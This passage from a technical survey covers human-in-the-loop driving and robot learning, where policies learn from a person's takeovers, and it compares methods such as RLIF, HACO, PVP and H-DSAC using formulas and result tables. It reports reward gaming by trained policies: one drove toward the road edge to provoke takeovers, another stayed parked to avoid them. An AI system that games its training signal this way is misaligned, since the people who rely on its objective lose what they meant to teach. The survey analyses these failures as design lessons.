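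The experiments follow this pattern. In one, a simulated two-legged walker learned from experts of different quality, with scores scaled so that a good reference policy gets 100. With an expert that scored about 20, RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12. When the same expert took over at random moments, RLIF fell to 19. With an excellent expert, timing hardly mattered. RLIF scored 109 with well-timed takeovers and 107 with random ones, and a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113.

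The well-timed takeovers in these simulations came from a value function that compared the expert's action with the policy's at every step. Real drivers can't compare actions so precisely, and RLIF did worse when Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate. They also tested RLIF on a robot arm supervised by a real person, but not on a vehicle. In 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, and it succeeded every time. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts.

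Because RLIF gives no reward above 0, a car that stands still and draws no takeover would get a perfect score, a problem that a robot arm mostly avoids. RLIF works only if the person also takes over when the car is too cautious. Drivers do this, as the Porsche driver did by pressing the accelerator, but excessive caution and a near-collision then have to count as equally bad.

### Systems that request a takeover

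All these methods require someone to watch continuously. Kahn and colleagues called this tedious and costly, and suggested that a robot might indicate when it needs watching. Other researchers had already begun to build robots that do this.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks on the same task and measures how much their actions differ. Where the actions differ widely, the networks have probably had little training, so the expert acts. The learner may act only if the disagreement is low and its action is also close to the expert's. Menda and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot. They also pointed out a weakness, that it treats familiar situations as safe. A narrow gap between parked cars, for example, stays dangerous however often the system has driven through it. Kelly and colleagues used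 the same measure of disagreement for the risk threshold in their HG-DAgger experiments.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added an estimate of the chance that the robot will complete its task. The robot requests help if the situation is unfamiliar or that chance is low. The user sets how often the robot may ask for help, such as in 1% of steps, and the software sets the threshold for each condition so that about 1% of past situations would have met that condition.

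In one study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a peg. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, while participants played a memory game between requests for help, compared with 5.1 with HG-DAgger, when participants watched all three robots and didn't play the game. People are poor at watching three things at once, so a system that directs their attention can help even if its requests are imperfect.

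Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, applied the idea in a driving simulator and showed how disagreement between networks can mislead. In one example, the car ahead turned suddenly and the expert wanted to take over, but the networks agreed with each other. In another, the networks disagreed on a curve that the policy handled well. They instead trained a function to predict whether the policy's action differs from what the expert would do, and the system requests help when the function's value is high.

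Cai and colleagues' policy completed 82% of test drives with 2,000 steps of expert control, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The expert was a trained network that completed 84%, and the researchers did no tests with people. They also counted the expert's effort only while it was in control. That is fair if nobody needs to watch the rest of the time, but on a public road that would require a system that never misses a dangerous situation.

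### A threshold that moves

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, from August 2026, combines requests for help with reinforcement learning. Its system, SAGE, trains an ensemble of networks to predict what the sensors will register next and how likely a safety violation is. From these predictions it computes a number called *fear*:

fear = β × predicted safety cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty of the prediction

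A second number, *curiosity*, measures how far the last prediction was from what the sensors then registered. High curiosity lowers the threshold for requesting a takeover:

threshold = highest threshold − ρ × (highest threshold − lowest threshold)

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with recent curiosity. Suppose β is 0.5, the predicted cost 0.4 and the uncertainty 0.6, so that fear is 0.5. Let the threshold range from 0.4 to 0.8. In a familiar place with ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.76 and the policy keeps driving. If recent predictions have been poor and ρ is 0.9, the threshold drops to 0.44 and the expert takes over. Curiosity can only rise after something unexpected has happened, so it makes the system more cautious after a surprise but does not foresee one.

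In the field tests, a small ground robot with a laser scanner drove 20 times in each of four indoor layouts, averaging less than half a metre per second. Two layouts had fixed obstacles, and the other two had one moving vehicle as an obstacle. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, HG-DAgger in 70, and a conventional path planner in 58. The planner never failed with fixed obstacles but failed in more than half of the trials with the moving vehicle. If the trials were independent, SAGE's 80 successes are still consistent with a true failure rate of almost 4%.

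In one layout, the obstacle vehicle repeatedly crossed the robot's path. At first, the robot's fear signal exceeded the threshold and the expert took over, typically by stopping abruptly. Over nine cycles of driving and retraining, the robot learned to steer around the back of the obstacle vehicle without stopping.

The robot could improve on its teacher because of its training objective. It is rewarded for progress toward the goal, so it gets little reward for stopping. SAGE also copies the expert less when the value function assigns a higher value to the policy's own action. If the detour's value is one point higher than that of the expert's stop, the stop gets a weight of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If the stop's value is one point higher, its weight is about 2.7. RLIF also lets a robot improve on its teacher, but it does this by learning from the need for a correction, whether or not the correction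 was good.

Still, this was one manoeuvre around one vehicle that kept repeating the same kind of movement, so the robot may have learned to respond to that movement rather than to pass moving vehicles in general.

SAGE's tests with cars were all in simulators, and in most of them the "expert" was another trained policy. In 100 test scenarios based on recorded traffic, with other vehicles made deliberately aggressive, SAGE collided in 13.2% of drives, compared with 43.8% for a standard RL policy. That is a large improvement, but the collision rate is still far too high for real roads.

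### What changes at road speed

A vehicle's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. The table uses a deceleration of 5 m/s² and leaves out human reaction time. LaND's speed is its average over the six hours of data collection.

| Vehicle | Speed | Distance covered in one second | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE's robot | 1.7 km/h | 0.5 m | 2 cm |
| LaND's robot | 2.9 km/h | 0.8 m | 6 cm |
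| Car | 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 6.9 m |
| Car | 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 19.3 m |

The person following LaND's robot could wait to take over until it was plainly about to hit the bicycle. A driver at 50 km/h has to decide tens of metres earlier, when the car might still correct itself. Takeovers in a car will therefore include more false alarms, and a network must predict them much further ahead. The training data would also be hard to collect, because one takeover every nine metres would mean about one a second at 30 km/h.

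The larger gap is in handling other road users. LaND's network works from a single image, which can show where a car is but not how fast it is moving. SAGE's robot receives the distance to the nearest object in each direction, but not the object's speed. Recent robots with more capable navigation have similar limits. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a parked truck forced the robot toward the oncoming lane, and the operator pressed the emergency stop because the robot could not detect and avoid fast cars. In *WayTrace* (2026), the operator paused a robot at a tram crossing to check for trams because the robot could not yet react to them. Without something like Wayve's undo task, a network trained on such a pause could learn to avoid the crossing.

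How certain the system has to be before it asks for help also depends on how bad a missed takeover would be. A request is worthwhile when the probability of an accident, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm of interrupting the operator. If a sidewalk collision takes up a minute of the operator's time and a request takes ten seconds, the robot should ask for help when the probability of a collision is above one in six. If a serious crash is a million times as bad as an unnecessary request, a car should ask when the probability is above one in a million. A network can learn to tell likely failures from unlikely ones from a log with 1,926 takeovers, but it can't learn from that log whether a risk is one in a million or one in ten thousand. ThriftyDAgger's budget doesn't solve this problem, because it sets the threshold by how much time the person has, not by how bad a failure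 would be.

Asking for help also works only if the vehicle can wait for an answer. The robots in Hoque and colleagues' study stood idle for an average of 26 steps while the participant was busy elsewhere. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres for every second the driver takes to respond, and stopping in its lane to wait may cause a collision.

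## Volunteers correcting a simulated car

Most research on teaching cars through takeovers uses driving simulators. A missed takeover there does no real damage. The simulated car hits a bus or a traffic cone, and the software starts the next attempt. Researchers can also repeat the same traffic with different people and learning methods, which is almost impossible on a public road. Kendall and colleagues had only one car on one short road. Simulator studies have involved up to 40 people, so researchers can test, for example, whether the person correcting the car has to be a good driver.

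### Forty people at a steering wheel

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore released a preprint on Hug-DRL (human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning). Wu, Huang and colleagues published the journal version, *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, in 2023. Volunteers sat at a steering wheel in front of three monitors and watched a simulated car learn to overtake three vehicles on a two-lane road while two pedestrians crossed at varying points.

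The policy controlled only the steering. Its input was a 45-by-80-pixel image in which the simulator had labelled each pixel by the type of object it belonged to.

A volunteer who turned the wheel by more than five degrees got full control of the steering. Control went back to the policy once the wheel angle had not changed for 0.2 seconds, so nobody had to press a button.

In the main comparison, ten licensed drivers practised for 30 minutes and then guided three algorithms, without knowing which was which. Each training run lasted 500 episodes. The volunteers could take over in 30 of every 100 episodes, and the monitors were off for the other 70.

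### How a correction reaches the actor

Hug-DRL builds on TD3, a successor to the DDPG algorithm in Wayve's car. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions.

The person's actions go into the replay buffer, so the critics learn how good they were. But the actor learns from how the critic's estimate changes close to the actor's *own* action. If the person steered very differently, the actor may not move toward that better action at all. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second term to the actor's loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For steps under human control, the loss is

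loss = −(critic's estimate) + w × (person's steering − actor's steering)²

The second term pulls the actor toward the person's steering. Its weight is

w = λᵏ × (max[eᴬ, 1] − 1)

A is the critic's estimate for the person's action minus its estimate for the actor's action, which Wu and colleagues call the Q-advantage. The variable k is the number of episodes so far, and λ is slightly below 1. The table shows the weight for λ = 0.99, a value chosen for illustration.

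| Q-advantage of the person's action | Weight at the start | After 100 episodes | After 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 2.34 | 0.04 |

The decay is based on the idea that the policy needs less help as it improves. But it depends only on how long training has lasted, so a late correction counts for little even in a completely new situation.

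A separate experiment shows why the extra term matters. Fifteen new volunteers guided a trained policy for 10 episodes, and it then drove 20 more alone. During the guided episodes, all three algorithms averaged a reward of just over 1. Afterward, the average fell to 0.92 for Hug-DRL and 0.76 for an older method that gave human actions a fixed weight. A method that passed human actions to the critic but not to the actor lost most of its improvement, falling to 0.19.

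### What the guidance achieved

The first column of results below comes from training, and the second from five new scenarios in which nobody helped the car.

| Method | Average steps per training episode | Success in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | 93.1 | 100% |
| Guidance with a fixed weight | 83.2 | 65.3% |
| Guidance to the critic only | 75.8 | 76.9% |
| TD3 without guidance | 44.3 | 84.6% |
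| DAgger | – | 84.6% |
| Behavioural cloning | – | 73.1% |

Hug-DRL needed 171 episodes to reach the average reward that the fixed-weight method reached after 500, or about a third as many. Wu and colleagues report this as a 192% improvement in efficiency (500/171 − 1).

The training figures favour the guided methods because volunteers did some of the driving. Tests without human help are a fairer comparison, and in those the two older forms of guidance did worse than no guidance. Wu and colleagues suggest that poor human actions disrupted what those policies learned. Takeovers can therefore make a policy worse if the algorithm handles them badly.

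Hug-DRL's perfect score is also somewhat uncertain. The reported percentages are consistent with 26 test drives per method. If so, Hug-DRL completed four more drives than unguided TD3, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

### Replaying the useful corrections more often

A few hundred human actions may rarely be sampled from a buffer that holds many thousands of the policy's own. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* with PHIL, a method that makes two additions to human-guided TD3.

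The first addition changes how often each record is used in training. Wayve's car already replayed a record more often when the critic had predicted it badly. PHIL gives human actions a bonus on top of that:

priority = size of the prediction error + a small constant + eᴬ

Suppose two records each have a prediction error of 0.5, one from the policy and one from a person whose action has a Q-advantage of 1. Their priorities are about 0.5 and 3.2, so if the chance of replay is proportional to priority, training uses the human record about six times as often. A poor human action with a Q-advantage of −2 has a priority of about 0.64, not much more than the policy's 0.5.

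Both parts of the priority were useful. The policy learned faster with prediction error alone, but its final performance was better with the Q-advantage alone. Learning was slower with the Q-advantage, probably because the critic needs some training before its comparisons are meaningful.

The second addition is a penalty of 10 points, the same as for a collision, at the first step of each takeover. Later steps carry no penalty because the person is already correcting the problem. The penalised record contains the person's first action rather than the policy's mistake, but the critic passes the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers the value of the step before the takeover by 9 points. RLIF instead penalises the policy's last step directly.

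PHIL learned two tasks in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The first was a left turn across traffic that would not yield. PHIL matched the best final reward of the other methods in fewer than 50 episodes, which Wu and colleagues describe as an efficiency gain of over 700%. The second was driving in dense highway traffic, where the gain was over 120%.

For these comparisons, Wu and colleagues used a network trained to imitate a person's corrections instead of volunteers. They fixed the conditions under which it would take over, so that every algorithm received the same kind of help. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the variation in real people's timing and judgement.

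### Learning without a reward

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which, unlike Hug-DRL and PHIL, does not need a hand-written reward.

HACO's critic learns proxy values, an idea that the later method of proxy value propagation also uses. At each takeover, training raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the person overrode:

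critic's loss = (target − value of the action taken)² + (value of the policy's action − value of the person's action)

The second part applies only during takeovers. The target is the discounted estimate for the next step, with no reward added, so that high values spread back from the person's corrections to the driving that leads to them. The policy also gets a bonus for varying its actions, which encourages it to explore whatever the person allows.

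If the person's corrections have high values, the policy can raise its score by causing takeovers. When Li and colleagues trained a version without protection against this, the car drove straight toward the edge of the road and failed every test.

HACO closes the loophole by charging a cost at the first step of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cosine similarity of the policy's action and the person's action

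The cosine similarity is 1 when two actions point in the same direction and −1 when they are opposite. For example, an action could be a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the policy chose (0.6, 0.8), the cost is 0.2 when the person chose (0, 1) and 2 when the person chose (−0.6, −0.8). The measure doesn't depend on the strength of the actions, so braking gently where the person braked hard would have a cost of 0.

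A seemingly simpler fixed cost of 1 per takeover also failed every test, and the car learned to stay where it started. Li and colleagues attribute this to late takeovers, when the policy may already be correcting its own mistake. A fixed cost penalizes that correction in full, while the cosine cost is small if the person's action is similar to the car's. The risk that a car would avoid takeovers by staying parked was only theoretical with RLIF, but it occurred here.

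### Fewer crashes, mostly because training was shorter

Li and colleagues used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads automatically. They trained the car on 50 scenes with traffic, cones and warning triangles, then tested it on 50 others without human help. In the table, SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a hand-written reward and a collision penalty. Weighted regression is the takeover-based copying method from 2020.

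| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Success in new scenes | Collisions per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Weighted regression | 50,000 | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| Behavioural cloning | 36,000 | – | 1% | 1.00 |
| Human driver | – | – | 98% | 0.16 |

The person controlled the car for 8,316 of HACO's 30,000 steps. Training took about 50 minutes, so the person drove for roughly 14 minutes. A car trained by behavioural cloning on an hour of expert driving almost never reached the destination.

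SAC had 92 times as many collisions in training as HACO, mostly because it trained for much longer. HACO collided about once per 1,000 steps, SAC about 2.8 times, and HG-DAgger 0.8 times, even though HG-DAgger's final policy was useless. An attentive person keeps training relatively safe whatever the algorithm, but with HACO the person doesn't have to supervise for long.

On average, the finished policy still hit something in most test drives, and it had nearly five times as many collisions as the human driver. It was also slow and overcautious, which Li and colleagues attribute to the volunteers usually braking to rescue the car. In a second test in CARLA, HACO learned from 8,000 steps and matched an RL method that had used 500,000, but both completed only 35% of drives in a new town.

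HAIM-DRL keeps HACO's proxy values and takeover penalty, and adds a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind. To calculate it, Huang and colleagues compare the current average speed of the cars behind with their predicted speed if the automated car continues its current action for a short time. Hard braking would slow those cars, so the policy would receive a penalty even without a takeover.

### Correcting a large pre-trained model

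More recent work starts from models that already drive. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented HiL-OBC in *Learning from Human Driving* in June 2026. It uses imitation learning rather than RL. Drivers watched existing models drive in CARLA and corrected them with a keyboard. A small additional network learned the corrections and also learned to predict when a takeover was needed. The car then blends two actions:

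final action = P × learned human action + (1 − P) × original model's action

where P is the predicted probability of a takeover. Blending gives smooth transitions, but it can also produce an action that neither source would choose. If the original model passes an obstacle on the left and the learned correction passes on the right, the average leads straight into it.

Shi and colleagues report that the driving score of LMDrive, a model built around a large language model, rose 32% on long routes after correction, from 27.0 to 35.6. They define the score as the share of the route completed multiplied by a score for obeying traffic rules. Multiplying the reported averages gives 35.6 for the corrected model but 34.0 for the original, which would make the gain only about 5%. Averaging route by route can produce different figures, so this isn't necessarily an error, but the size of the gain is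 uncertain. On the long routes, the corrected model got further, but its score for obeying traffic rules fell from 0.72 to 0.65. On shorter routes it improved on both measures.

Too little human data could make the driving worse. With at most 1,500 frames of human control, the long-route score was 26.5, slightly below the original model's. Shi and colleagues think the network had seen too few corrections to predict when one was needed.

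### Does the teacher have to drive well?

Wu and colleagues conclude that Hug-DRL doesn't require special skill from the volunteers. They recruited ten people who had not practised on the simulator, five of whom had no driving licence. Average reward over all of training was −0.48 with these people and −0.21 with the ten practised drivers. Wu and colleagues report that the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). But if the reported standard deviations (0.17 and 0.14) describe the variation among the ten people in each group, an ordinary t-test gives p of about 0.001. Practice therefore seems to have helped. The study found no significant difference between people with and without a licence, but with five people per group, the test could detect only a large one.

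Other results suggest that these tasks require only modest skill. Shi and colleagues found that corrections from experienced drivers led to driving scores only 2% to 3% higher than corrections from inexperienced drivers did, and they note that the simulator's tasks were easy for both groups. When Wu and colleagues replaced a third of the artificial teacher's actions with random ones, PHIL's performance hardly changed. Random actions are probably easier to filter out than plausible but wrong ones, such as always braking late.

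HAIM-DRL assumes the opposite. Its safety guarantee for training requires an expert who rarely acts unsafely and rarely misses a necessary takeover, and Huang and colleagues allowed their human expert no more than one failure. The two positions are compatible, because a clumsy teacher may be good enough to show the policy roughly where to steer, while preventing crashes during training takes reliable judgement.

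It is less clear how often the person should help. Wu and colleagues asked their ten practised drivers to repeat the training while watching every episode. The drivers then controlled 25% of steps instead of 15%. The reward rose earlier but ended at a similar level, and the drivers found occasional guidance less tiring. In episodes without human help, continuous guidance gave a somewhat higher reward (−0.26 compared with −0.42, p = 0.064). But the drivers had practised for another half-hour by then, so the comparison can't separate the effect of continuous guidance from that of practice.

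Fewer, longer takeovers cut HACO's success rate from 83% to 40%, although Li and colleagues tried this only once. One likely reason is that HACO penalizes the car only at the start of a takeover, so one long takeover gives less information about mistakes than several short ones.

Occasional guidance saves effort only in a simulator, because someone would have to watch a real car during the other 70 episodes too. Even in the simulator, Li and colleagues had participants rest for at least three hours after each session of about an hour.

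### From the simulator to a real vehicle

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took the next step in this line of work by training a policy in simulation to change lanes and overtake, then transferring it to a real vehicle. Jingda Wu, the lead author of the Hug-DRL papers, co-wrote their paper, *Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning Using Multi Q-Advantage for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

*Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller version, which combines several critics to estimate the Q-advantage. This addresses a weakness of Hug-DRL, whose weights are only as reliable as its critic. The combined estimate guides both the actor's training and the choice of records to replay.

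The abstract reports 167% better sample efficiency than standard RL on three safety-critical tasks. If this was calculated as it was for Hug-DRL, the method needed about 37% as much driving as standard RL. The method also performed 14% better than an earlier human-guided method.

To prepare the policy for a real car, Wang and colleagues used domain randomization, which varies the simulation during training so that the policy doesn't depend on the details of one virtual world. They also added a step that cleans up the labelled images the policy receives. In the abstract, they call the deployment successful but give no distance, speed or takeover rate.

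| Method | Measured in simulation | Done with a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | Training with 40 volunteers, five new scenarios | Nothing |
| PHIL | Training with an artificial teacher, six scenarios | Policy ran on a robotic vehicle but responded to simulated traffic |
| HACO | Training with one person per run, new roads and a new town | Nothing |
| Q-advantage method (2026) | Sample efficiency and performance on three tasks | Deployment, without figures in the abstract |
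| HiL-OBC | Driving scores on three sets of routes | Nothing |

PHIL's robotic vehicle received the state of the simulated traffic over a wireless network and sent its commands back. The test showed that the on-board computer and the connection were fast enough, but not whether the policy could work with real sensors.

### What is likely to carry over

The failures are probably the results that apply best to real cars. HACO's car drove toward the edge of the road because its training objective encouraged it to seek takeovers, and better cameras or real traffic would not change that. The same applies to the car that never started moving.

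The numbers are less likely to hold on a real car. Hug-DRL received perfectly labelled images, and HACO received 240 exact distance readings to nearby vehicles. A real car has to work out labels and distances from imperfect sensor data. This difference can matter a great deal, as it did for Wayve's 2018 car, which learned from raw images far more slowly on the road than in its simulator.

HACO's 30 training collisions amount to one every 100 seconds, with an attentive person at the wheel. The scenes were deliberately full of obstacles, but a rate close to that would be unacceptable in a real car. A driver on a road would have to take over earlier than a volunteer at a desk, so more takeovers would be unnecessary, and PHIL would still penalise the driving that led to them. Drivers' attention also fades on long, uneventful journeys, and a 50-minute session with frequent takeovers hardly tests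 this.

Other road users are simpler in a simulator, too. The surrounding cars in PHIL's tasks followed a standard formula for keeping their distance, while real drivers also change lanes, look away and brake late. HAIM-DRL uses the same formula both to simulate the human drivers behind the car and to predict how they will react, so its predictions fit its own simulated traffic well.

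## A vehicle trained on campus roads in Tianjin

In *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a team at Tianjin University in China reported training a vehicle on campus roads, among the pedestrians, cyclists and cars that happened to be there. The vehicle's policy started from random parameters and learned from a driver who could take over at any time. After about two and a quarter hours of training, the vehicle completed its route without help.

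The team's method, human-guided distributional soft actor-critic (H-DSAC), works without a hand-written reward, as HACO does. It combines two earlier methods. Proxy value propagation (PVP) turns takeovers into values, and the distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC) estimates a range for each value instead of a single number. The lead author, Zeqiao Li, is not the Li who led the work on HACO.

### What the policy received

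Wayve's Twizy had to find the lane in a camera image. The Tianjin vehicle's policy got its position in the lane as a number. A navigation system located the vehicle, and detection software picked out obstacles, mainly from a laser scanner. The policy then worked from three kinds of input:

- the vehicle's speed, its sideways distance from the middle of the lane, and its heading relative to the lane
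- 240 distances to nearby vehicles and obstacles, in the same format as in the MetaDrive simulator
- the next 30 checkpoints on the route, with an instruction to go straight, turn left or turn right

Ten times a second, it returned an acceleration and a steering angle.

Other software did all the perception, so the policy was not an end-to-end model in the usual sense, although Li and colleagues describe this as end-to-end driving. The inputs omit other road users' speeds and represent a pedestrian eight metres away the same way as a post at that distance.

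The route instructions address a problem that Kendall and colleagues foresaw, where a car gets more reward by avoiding difficult turns. H-DSAC does not reward the vehicle for following instructions, but the driver would presumably take over if the vehicle went straight when it should have turned.

### Labels instead of rewards

Several of the people behind HACO developed PVP, which they first published in 2023. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A takeover produces two actions for the same state. Next to the parked van, for example, the policy wants to hold its course and the driver steers left. PVP tells the critic what these two actions are worth: +1 for the driver's and −1 for the one the driver overrode. The critic trains to reduce

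label loss = (value of driver's action − 1)² + (value of overridden action + 1)²

which is zero only when both values match their labels.

Using the labels as rewards in ordinary RL fails because a reward belongs to an action that the vehicle actually carried out. The critic's target for a step includes the value of the next state, and nobody knows which state would have followed if the car had held its course. The −1 for the overridden action therefore can't be used, and only the +1 for human actions remains. Peng and colleagues tried this, and the policy learned to misbehave constantly because takeovers brought more +1 rewards. HACO's unprotected version had a similar fault.

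Multiplying out the label loss shows how PVP differs from HACO:

label loss = 2 × (value of overridden action − value of driver's action) + (value of driver's action)² + (value of overridden action)² + 2

HACO's critic also minimises the difference in the first bracket. On its own, that term pushes the two values apart without limit, so the squared terms are needed to limit the gap. In Peng and colleagues' tests in the CARLA simulator, PVP succeeded in 73% of drives with the squared terms and 27% without them.

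The problem is worst when people give extreme commands. Volunteers with a gamepad tended to push the stick as far as it would go, and HACO then failed every test drive in MetaDrive. PVP succeeded in 92% of test drives with a gamepad and 81% with a steering wheel, although these figures seem to come from one training run each.

### How a label reaches earlier driving

The labels cover only the moments when the person was driving. For all steps, with or without a takeover, PVP also trains the critic with the temporal-difference rule from the van example, but with the reward set to zero. The value of each step should then equal

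0.99 × value of the next state and the policy's action there

where 0.99 is PVP's discount factor. The label therefore fades slowly as it moves back through the drive. The table compares this with the discount of 0.9 that Wayve used.

| Steps before the label | Time at 10 steps per second | Value of a +1 label with discount 0.99 | With discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 s | 0.90 | 0.35 |
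| 50 | 5 s | 0.61 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 10 s | 0.37 | 0.00003 |
| 300 | 30 s | 0.05 | almost 0 |

A correction can therefore affect how the policy drives ten seconds earlier, about the time a driver needs to slow down for a junction. Li and colleagues don't state the discount they used for H-DSAC, so the table applies to it only if they used the same discount as PVP.

The −1 label spreads to earlier steps only as long as the policy would repeat its mistake. Suppose the car holds its course for one step and arrives in the state where the driver takes over. The target for that step is −0.99 if the current policy would still hold its course in the takeover state, and changes to +0.99 once the policy has learned to steer left there. RLIF, by contrast, penalises the step before a takeover even after the policy has learned the correction.

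In principle, this method might give a higher value to driving toward a van and then correcting than to a long, uneventful stretch far from any label, where the value fades toward zero. This is less likely because the person also drives in ordinary situations, especially at the start, so plain lane keeping gets +1 labels too. Peng and colleagues advised their participants to drive the first one or two attempts entirely by themselves. Takeovers became rarer as training went on, so the problem doesn't seem to have done much harm.

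PVP depends heavily on spreading the labels. After training with keyboard takeovers in the MetaDrive simulator, it succeeded in 86% of test drives, but in only 22% when Peng and colleagues trained it on the labels without spreading them. It did no better when they added the simulator's own reward, succeeding in 76%.

PVP also keeps human and automated driving in separate buffers and draws half of every training batch from each. Like PHIL's replay bonus, this keeps the person's few actions in use during training. Before this change, the car sometimes lost the ability to pull away at the start of a drive, even after several demonstrations, because pulling away takes only a moment and produces few records.

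H-DSAC's target also includes a bonus for varying its actions, which the table above omits. With a discount of 0.99, even a bonus of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.99 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.99 over a long drive, about as much as a label. H-DSAC adjusts the weight of this bonus during training, and the labels can guide the policy reliably only if the bonus stays very small.

### What a distribution of values adds

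The critics described so far give one number for each action. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (Duan, Guan and colleagues, 2020) uses a critic that gives two, the mean and the standard deviation of a normal distribution. The mean is the value the earlier critics give, and the standard deviation, σ, describes how widely the outcomes vary.

They wanted to stop the critic from overrating actions. Suppose three steering commands are each worth 0.5, but the critic estimates them at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The policy picks the third, so the next update uses 0.8 as the value of that state, which makes the estimate for the previous step too high as well. Even if the critic's errors are random in both directions, its values end up too high overall because the policy keeps choosing actions that the critic overestimates.

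With a distribution, the training step for the mean is proportional to

(target − mean) / σ²

If the target is 0.3 above the mean, the critic moves by 0.3 units when σ is 1 and by 0.075 units when σ is 2. The critic therefore learns more slowly where outcomes vary a lot or its own errors are large. Duan and colleagues show that the upward error from each update shrinks by the same factor. At a crossing where pedestrians sometimes step out, one lucky pass without a takeover raises the critic's value estimate only slightly.

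When σ is below 1, the formula makes updates larger. At 0.5, every update is four times as large. Duan and colleagues therefore never let σ fall below 1. H-DSAC probably needs a limit too, because it treats the labels as certain. The critic can match a label exactly only by shrinking σ to zero, and the updates grow without bound as σ shrinks. Li and colleagues give no minimum, only a factor that controls how fast σ changes. Their printed update rule for overridden actions has a target of +1 instead of −1. This is probably a misprint, since the loss function they derive the rule from has −1.

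The policy in H-DSAC depends only on the mean and the bonus for variety, so a wide distribution doesn't make the vehicle more careful. If braking and driving on have the same mean, the policy doesn't favor braking, even if driving on has a much wider spread that includes very bad outcomes. The distribution affects how steadily the critic learns, but σ isn't used directly to choose an action.

It is also unclear how much the distribution contributes to H-DSAC's results. PVP builds on TD3, whose policy always gives the same command in the same state, whereas H-DSAC's policy includes randomness, so comparing the two methods tests both changes at once. When Peng and colleagues tried a random policy with PVP, success in CARLA fell from 73% to 20%, the person had to drive almost twice as much, and participants said the car swerved so often that it was hard to react in time. H-DSAC did well with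 a random policy, so the distribution may have offset some of these problems. The Tianjin team does not report how tiring the vehicle was to supervise.

### Fifty thousand steps in the simulator

Before the road run, Li and colleagues compared H-DSAC with other methods in MetaDrive. They trained on 20 scenes with traffic and obstacles and tested on ten others without human help. During training, the human supervisor used a steering wheel. In the table, "±" shows the reported spread between training runs. H-DSAC and PVP had three runs, and the RL methods without a human supervisor had five.

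| Method | Total steps | Human steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per test drive | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 ± 5 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.83 ± 0.05 |
| PVP | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 ± 3 | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| Weighted regression | 50,000 | 37,100 | 49 | 4.00 | 0.70 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | 50,000 | – | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0 |
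| DSAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,440 ± 3,590 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,940 ± 3,240 | 1.00 ± 0.28 | 0.73 ± 0.13 |
| Human driver | – | 50,000 | 23 | 0.39 | 0.97 |

H-DSAC had the highest success rate of the trained policies, but its lead was small. Its spread overlaps with those of PVP and DSAC, and an ordinary t-test comparing it with PVP, on three runs each, gives p of about 0.4. The difference in collisions is clearer, with H-DSAC having half as many per test drive as PVP. All the trained policies did much worse than the human driver, who reached the destination in 97% of drives.

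Behavioural cloning had the fewest collisions per test drive but never reached the destination. Its average score, which depends largely on distance covered, was 59, compared with 378 for the human driver. The car probably did not travel far enough to have many collisions, so a low collision count is meaningful only alongside a success rate.

Some of these figures also appear in earlier papers and are not independent evidence. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same team a few months earlier, lists a method called D-PVP with the same test results as H-DSAC, down to the second decimal. The two papers most likely report the same runs. The human driver's 0.39 collisions and 97% success also match the figures in the original PVP paper, which describes a smaller set of recordings, so they may not come from a new measurement.

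### Counting steps, watching time and human driving

H-DSAC needed one-twentieth as many steps as SAC. The time saved depends on whose time is counted. The table converts steps to time at ten steps per second, the rate Peng and colleagues used in MetaDrive.

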